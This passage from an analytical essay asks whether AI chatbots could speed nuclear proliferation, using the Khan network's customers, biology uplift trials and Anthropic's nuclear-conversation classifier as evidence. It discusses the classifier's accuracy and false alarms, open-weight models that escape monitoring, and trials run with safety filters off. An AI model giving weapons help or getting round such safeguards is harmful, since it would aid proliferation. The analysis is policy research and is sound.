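| Contact with experienced people | Khan throughout; reported Chinese technicians | Reported stay at Khan's laboratory | Technical meetings from 1994 | European expert until 1992; no training in assembly | German engineers |
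| Industry | Weak; relied on foreign suppliers | Already copying and exporting missiles | Made all P-1 parts by about 2002 | Weak | Large, well-equipped secret sites |
| Commitment | Strong | Strong from the late 1990s | Few staff until 1997, then more | Divided | Strong in the 1980s |
| Interruption | None | None known | Suspended for 26 months | Embargo; ended in 2003 | War in 1991 |

The centrifuge design better explains how much a plant could produce than which countries could build one. Pakistan and Iran ran cascades of the P-1, but Libya did not.

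Contact with experienced people matches the countries' results better, though not perfectly. Every country that completed a cascade had some, and North Korea and Pakistan apparently had the most. Libya, however, employed a foreign expert for about a decade without result. Training people abroad can even lead a country to lose them. Hymans describes how Yugoslavia sent many young scientists and engineers to Western laboratories from the early 1950s, while its leader, Tito, had nuclear ambitions. Thousands of Yugoslav scientists and engineers eventually left for jobs in the West, and some of those who stayed worked against the bomb.

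Industrial capacity clearly distinguishes North Korea from Libya, but Pakistan succeeded with weak industry by buying abroad. Buying abroad was easier for Pakistan in the 1970s, when its suppliers faced looser export controls, than for Libya after 2000. Iraq had good equipment but still produced no highly enriched uranium.

Political commitment is the hardest cause to judge, because a programme's results can change it. Hymans argues that leaders lose interest when their projects go badly, and that analysts who blame failure on weak commitment have reversed cause and effect. He notes that France's bomb project did well with only lukewarm political support. Libya's hedging in the 1990s may therefore have resulted partly from its failures in the 1980s.

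A project's failure is weaker evidence if the project was interrupted. War stopped Iraq's project after about three and a half years. Pakistan's project had working prototypes but no plant at that stage, so we can't conclude from Iraq's record that its project would have failed. Libya's failure is better evidence because Libya had drawings for almost 13 years and complete machines for six. Iran's 26-month suspension explains only a small part of its project's 19 years.

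Iran and Libya make the most useful comparison because they bought the same older centrifuge model from the same seller, but only Iran built a plant. The difference must therefore lie in the recipients or in how they used the help. Iran eventually had more trained people, a university involved, workshops that could replace imported parts and a team that kept working on its failures. It had these advantages together, so it is impossible to tell from this comparison which mattered most.

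With five countries and at least five possible causes, several explanations fit the results equally well. North Korea had the better design, close contact with the network, a capable industry, a committed government and no known interruption, while Libya was weak in nearly all of these respects. Iran's history doesn't separate the causes either, because its period of extra staffing overlapped with its contact with the network.

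### Help that paid off slowly

Albright and Hinderstein claimed that Iran would probably have failed without the network. Montgomery's evidence that the network's customers were slow is compatible with this claim, because drawings that take 19 years to lead to a cascade are still decisive if the country would never have built one alone. Kemp's comparison is a more direct challenge to the claim, because he thinks Iran would almost certainly have succeeded by itself.

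Documents also keep their value while a buyer is unable to use them. Iran says it left its P-2 drawings unused for six years, but its first advanced centrifuges were based on them. The drawings became useful when Iran had enough people to work with them, so judging its purchases by the first decade would understate their total value.

Hymans pointed out that American and Israeli officials had repeatedly postponed their forecasts of an Iranian bomb, from 2000 to 2005, then 2010 and then 2015. He was right that the forecasts lacked credibility, and Iran still has no known weapon. But the stock of 60% uranium it had built up by June 2025 shows that a programme can come close to a bomb even after 25 years of wrong forecasts.

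Montgomery's claim that imported designs push aside better projects applies well to Pakistan but poorly to Iran, which had barely begun a project of its own. Without the network, Iran might have given up on centrifuges, since it could not buy enrichment plants openly. But it might also have developed a simple machine, as Australia did with six people or fewer. By the late 1990s Iran had a larger team, a university and workshops, which makes eventual success without Khan more likely than Albright and Hinderstein allowed. If Iran would have succeeded anyway, the purchase probably slowed it in the early years, when it was struggling with a difficult machine, and saved it time later, when it could build on the P-2.

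## What the cases suggest about AI assistance

Khan's customers received drawings, parts and sometimes advice, and most of them still took many years to build a cascade or never built one. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions on almost any subject, but they supply only information, so one might expect them to help a centrifuge programme even less. The strength of this comparison depends on how closely these models resemble what Khan sold.

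### The argument from the Khan network

Montgomery argues that Khan's help slowed the buyers down. He chose the network as the case in which a technology transfer was most likely to succeed, and he infers that technologies not developed for making bombs, such as AI and 3-D printing, are even less likely to speed up the spread of nuclear weapons. In his 2025 essay he expects their net effect to be small.

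He divides the spread of a technology into four stages: new users get access to it, use it regularly, and reorganise their work around it, and then other governments respond, for example with export controls, inspections or sabotage. Khan's customers got access easily but struggled with the next two stages because they lacked skilled people and good management. AI makes access easier still, since anyone can open a chatbot, but it doesn't obviously change the later stages. A government that cannot keep its engineers or check their work would have trouble using a chatbot's answers, as it would with centrifuge drawings.

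Montgomery writes little about chatbots as advisers. He mostly discusses AI as a way to find secret programmes, where he sees promise but mixed results so far. Some machine-learning systems that searched news articles for signs of proliferation failed to identify known risks. Applying his argument to chatbots therefore extends it, though in a natural way.

The premise is also weaker than he suggests, because North Korea made good use of the help it got. If these cases are a guide to AI, the same help could be nearly useless to one state and very valuable to another. A small average effect would then not be reassuring, because one more state succeeding as North Korea did would matter far more than several more failing as Libya did.

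### Why AI might be different

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, reply to Montgomery that his historical cases involved hardware, which is hard to absorb, while AI is a general tool that people everywhere already use. A state that wants help from it probably has people who can work with it. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone racers became the core of the army's drone operations. They also expect beginners to learn tacit knowledge from AI that they would otherwise have to learn from experts. In the worst case, they think, the best systems could rival whole weapon-design teams within a few years.

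The comparison with Ukraine is imperfect because the drone racers already had the skill the army needed. People who use chatbots at work have learned how to question a chatbot, not how to make thousands of identical machines. A country with many good machinists would be a closer parallel, but such a country had an advantage before AI existed.

Their point about commercial incentives is stronger. Hardly any customers would pay for a system built to help states get the bomb. But companies earn money from AI models that are good at science and engineering in general, and any help these models can give a weapons programme is a by-product. Detection tools have no comparable market, and governments have mostly improved them after a shock. Inspectors gained broader powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, and the exposure of Khan's network led to better analysis of trade and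 shipping data.

Both sides agree that governments tend to respond only after a danger appears. Montgomery expects the response to cancel most of the harm, while Allison and Herzog worry about the delay before it comes. In Khan's case the delay lasted sixteen years, but it did limited damage in Iran and Libya because those buyers were so slow. If AI made buyers faster, the same delay would do much more damage.

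### A simulated race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog turned this worry into a simulation. They gave one score to the technologies that help a state build and hide a weapons programme, and another to the technologies that help outsiders find it. The scores start at 20 and 50. The gap between them determines the chance that a secret programme comes to light:

gap = score for hiding − score for finding

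chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + exp(0.4 × gap))

In this formula, the chance of detection drops sharply as hiding overtakes detection. It is about 98% when hiding trails by ten points, 55% when the scores are equal and about 12% when hiding leads by ten, and it never falls below 10%. Allison and Herzog also assume that states start secret weapons programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. Each year in which hiding is clearly ahead therefore adds about 0.045 to the expected number of undetected programmes, and the years before that add almost nothing.

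The results thus depend mainly on when the score for hiding overtakes the score for finding. The hiding score follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 120, since even excellent AI cannot remove limits on materials. Allison and Herzog tried three growth rates, which they describe as doubling every three years, every 25 months and every seven months. The finding score rises by five points after three years and four more after seven. On these assumptions, the hiding score overtakes the finding score after about six years in the slow scenario, a little over four in the middle one and about one in the fast one.

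In some runs, governments also made three larger upgrades to detection, starting after one year. In others, more states made attempts when hiding was far ahead of detection, which raised the rate of attempts to as much as four times its starting value. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

| Growth of hiding technologies | Ordinary upgrades | Large early upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, more states tempted | Large early upgrades, more states tempted |
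|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Doubling every 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Doubling every 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Large early upgrades to detection nearly remove the risk in the slow scenario, but in the fast one they delay the point at which hiding outpaces detection by only about four months. Allison and Herzog also find that when growth is steep, upgrading two years earlier helps more than doubling the size of the upgrade. They conclude that better detection can contain moderate progress in AI, but that very fast progress would require governments to control the technology itself and reduce states' reasons for wanting the bomb.

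Allison and Herzog call the simulation a heuristic, not a forecast, and most of its inputs are judgements. The scores don't measure anything countable. The starting lead of 30 points makes it almost certain that a secret programme would be discovered today, which is hard to reconcile with Iran's fifteen years of secrecy. They derive the rate of attempts by giving about ten technically advanced states a 0.5% chance each per year, and check it against the secret programmes discovered since 1991, of which they count two that began after that date. Two events in 34 years are compatible with any rate from under 0.01 to about 0.2 a year, and the count omits undiscovered programmes. They acknowledge that the boost from tempted states, which has a large effect on the fast scenario, is based on plausibility rather than precedent.

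The growth rates are the most doubtful inputs. The fastest is based on how quickly some AI capabilities were doubling in 2025, but nobody has measured how much each such doubling helps a state build a weapon or hide the work. One of the reported sensitivity tests also seems to be wrong. Allison and Herzog write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but by their own formula it would cut the risk by about 6%.

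The largest omission concerns the point on which they disagree with Montgomery. Their equations count every undetected attempt as a success, although Libya's first centrifuge project escaped inspectors' notice and still produced nothing. The simulation shows how quickly a lead in detection could disappear, but it cannot show whether AI would have made Libya's engineers competent.

### Comparing a chatbot with what Khan sold

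A chatbot is more useful than drawings in one important respect, because it can answer questions, as Iraq's hired engineers did. It can do so at any hour, however basic or often repeated the questions are, and it can read a description or photograph of a problem. Its usefulness therefore falls somewhere between that of the drawings and that of the advisers.

How close AI assistance comes to an adviser depends on the kind of tacit knowledge involved. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 article on laboratory biology for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak distinguish expert judgement that could be written down but usually isn't, bodily skill, and knowledge spread across a team. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose failures that no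 document covers. They think people exaggerate the barrier by treating these kinds of knowledge as one.

The distinction is useful for centrifuges too, but the barrier there seems higher because a plant depends on many people who have learned to work together. A chatbot can plausibly supply some of the unwritten judgement, since much of it may be scattered across technical literature that no single engineer has read. But it cannot give a team practice, and it lacks the experience of the Pakistanis who reportedly received North Korean visitors at Kahuta, who had built and run the machines themselves.

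A beginner who follows a chatbot's mistaken instructions may blame the failure on their own workmanship, as Pakistan's engineers could when their drawings were faulty. But Khan's drawings stayed the same until somebody sold the buyer a better set, whereas AI companies replace their models with more accurate ones several times a year. A chatbot could therefore become more useful even if its users learned nothing.

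A chatbot supplies no parts, materials, workshops or money. This would seriously limit a state with weak industry, but a lack of goods is not always what stops a programme, since Libya had plenty of money and many parts and still failed. Union Carbide thought a country with weak industry needed information, advisers and equipment. A chatbot provides information and part of what advisers offer, but no equipment. Allison and Herzog expect 3-D printing to fill some of the gap. Montgomery doubts it, because printing needs demanding machinery and skills of its own, and he notes that there is no evidence so far that it has raised the risk of proliferation.

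Advice from a chatbot also leaves no cargo for an intelligence service to follow, and the trail of parts exposed Khan's network. Using a commercial chatbot does leave a record with the company that runs it, so a government would have good reason to hesitate before describing a secret programme to it. Open-weight models remove that deterrent because anyone can download them and run them privately. The state would still have to buy equipment and build a plant, so AI would remove only part of the trail.

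The biggest difference may be in the users. Khan sold to governments, but much of the concern about AI and weapons is about individuals or small groups with little training. The Khan cases are reassuring about such people, at least for enrichment. Libya could not manage enrichment with a state budget, 20 finished machines and years of time, so a few amateurs with a chatbot would have very little chance. The cases are less reassuring about capable states. Khan's help was most useful to North Korea, which already had a capable industry, and a better source of advice would probably also help such a government most.

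### What trials of AI assistance have measured

Researchers call the difference an aid makes to its user "uplift", and the best measurements of it come from biology. A member of the team behind the largest trial explains its purpose in reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. By early 2025, one AI model was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into successful laboratory work.

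Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and the AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Staff judged the results without knowing which group a sample came from.

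Hong and colleagues mainly measured how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group had somewhat higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in keeping cells alive, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the tasks were divided into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group had reached 21 of them.

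These results show that AI gave no dramatic help, but they cannot rule out a useful amount. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For the main outcome, the data are compatible with AI users succeeding anywhere from a quarter as often as the others to 2.6 times as often. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI users were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6.

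The forecasts were too optimistic about both the participants and AI. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including experienced forecasters and specialists in biosecurity and virology, to predict the outcome. On average, the respondents expected 12% of participants to succeed without AI and 27% with it. Experts evidently underestimated how difficult the work would be for a beginner.

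Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful source, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they learned more from watching somebody do the work than from reading about it. Over the weeks, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the others became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used AI more did not do better at the cell task.

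AI helped far more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. They also beat experts who used only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores. The AI models often did better still by themselves, so the beginners were not getting the most out of them.

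The two studies only partly support the idea that written knowledge is easy to convey and manual skill is not. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans in November 2026, is a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of the AI users' conversations and notebooks from the trial. It examined a task that began with a planning step on paper. The original analysis had credited 56 of the AI users with getting this step right, but only 29 had gone on to work from a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 of those 29 (41%) did succeed. Many failures that looked like clumsiness in the laboratory had therefore begun with a wrong plan, and the AI models had frequently given wrong advice.

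Rodriguez and colleagues also found that AI models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, but their finding does not show how much more, because some people who chose a wrong plan would no doubt have failed even with a right one.

### From a biology laboratory to a centrifuge plant

The trial by Hong and colleagues provides little direct evidence about nuclear work. Its differences from a centrifuge programme point in opposite directions, but two of them suggest that uplift could be lower in such a programme. The organisers supplied the laboratory, materials and machines, but obtaining these took up much of the effort in every programme that Khan helped. Each participant also worked alone on a small scale, whereas enrichment needs a large organisation that can produce thousands of identical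 machines and keep them running for years.

A state, however, would not rely on novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners could not recognise wrong answers or think of the right follow-up questions, while trained researchers can. They cite other studies in which AI has sped up professional scientists' work. A government programme would have engineers, years instead of weeks, and the chance to test advice on real equipment. Differences in competence would then matter more, as they did among Khan's customers.

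The AI models in the trial are also well out of date. By September 2026, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that its newest model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company thought the model still could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, though it was not certain. The ability to replace rare experts matters more for a centrifuge programme, since a shortage of them did much to hold Libya back.

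That document's headings cover chemical and biological weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research, but include no comparable assessment of nuclear risk. AI models may still be undergoing nuclear risk tests whose results are too sensitive to publish, since a detailed account of what a model can do for a weapons programme would itself help such a programme. Without those results, outsiders have to reason from biology and history, which provide only indirect evidence.

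### Nuclear safeguards and their critics

The best-documented safeguard against AI models giving out nuclear weapons information comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, had been testing the company's models since April 2024. Its experts tried to get weapons information out of them in a top-secret computing environment. A private company needs this help because its own staff may not know which answers would be dangerous.

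On 21 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with the NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories, Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. The classifier is a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could share outside government. Anthropic turned the list into the classifier and tested it on artificial conversations, so the agency did not have to reveal secrets and the company did not have to hand over its users' messages. The agency checked the results, and the two sides repeated the process.

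The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying test conversations and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test conversations were worrying. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of test prompts at more than 300, so about 80 would have been harmless. Finding no false alarms in 80 conversations is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 3 or 4%. In real use, harmless conversations about nuclear subjects must vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Even a 1% rate would mean flagging 10,000 innocent people for every million who asked about reactors or the news.

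The classifier did produce false alarms in real use. Anthropic said that during a period of heavy news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught members of the company's own testing team, who did not know it was running. At the time, it was an experiment that monitored only a portion of Claude's traffic.

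Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety. According to the institute, she called the promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater". She argued that an AI model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, Claude's classifier has nothing to protect.

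This is a fair objection to any claim that the classifier has averted a danger. The classifier's accuracy measures how well it recognises a type of conversation, not whether Claude's answers would have helped. Anthropic did not report in its announcement what the NNSA's testers had got out of the models. Khlaaf's view also fits the history of the drawings, since much of what made a centrifuge work was never put on paper and so could hardly be in a training set.

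However, her argument assumes that the danger lies in secrets, whereas Kemp found that public information was enough for a basic centrifuge. An AI model could be useful by explaining the open literature well, without knowing any secrets. Allison and Herzog add that AI models have begun to produce original scientific results, which weakens the idea that they are limited to what is in their training data. Even if a weapons programme could learn nothing new from a model, the programme's questions might usefully reveal its interest.

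In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) contrast AI with nuclear systems, for which Cold War risk analyses established levels of risk that society would accept. They write that governments have yet to agree on such levels for AI, and argue that the public should have a say in them. In another paper, Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that concern about AI and weapons of mass destruction draws attention away from the military use of commercial AI models. According to the AI Now Institute's summary, they think these models already endanger civilians. Neither argument shows that the nuclear risk is small, but both are reasons to ask which other concerns a safeguard against it displaces.

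A more practical limit is that other developers do not have to adopt the classifier method, which Anthropic offered them through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Open-weight models are even harder to supervise, because no company sees the conversations. Allison and Herzog want export-control agreements to cover open-weight models that users could adapt for proliferation. Such a rule would have to apply before a model's release, because nobody can recall the files once others have copied them.
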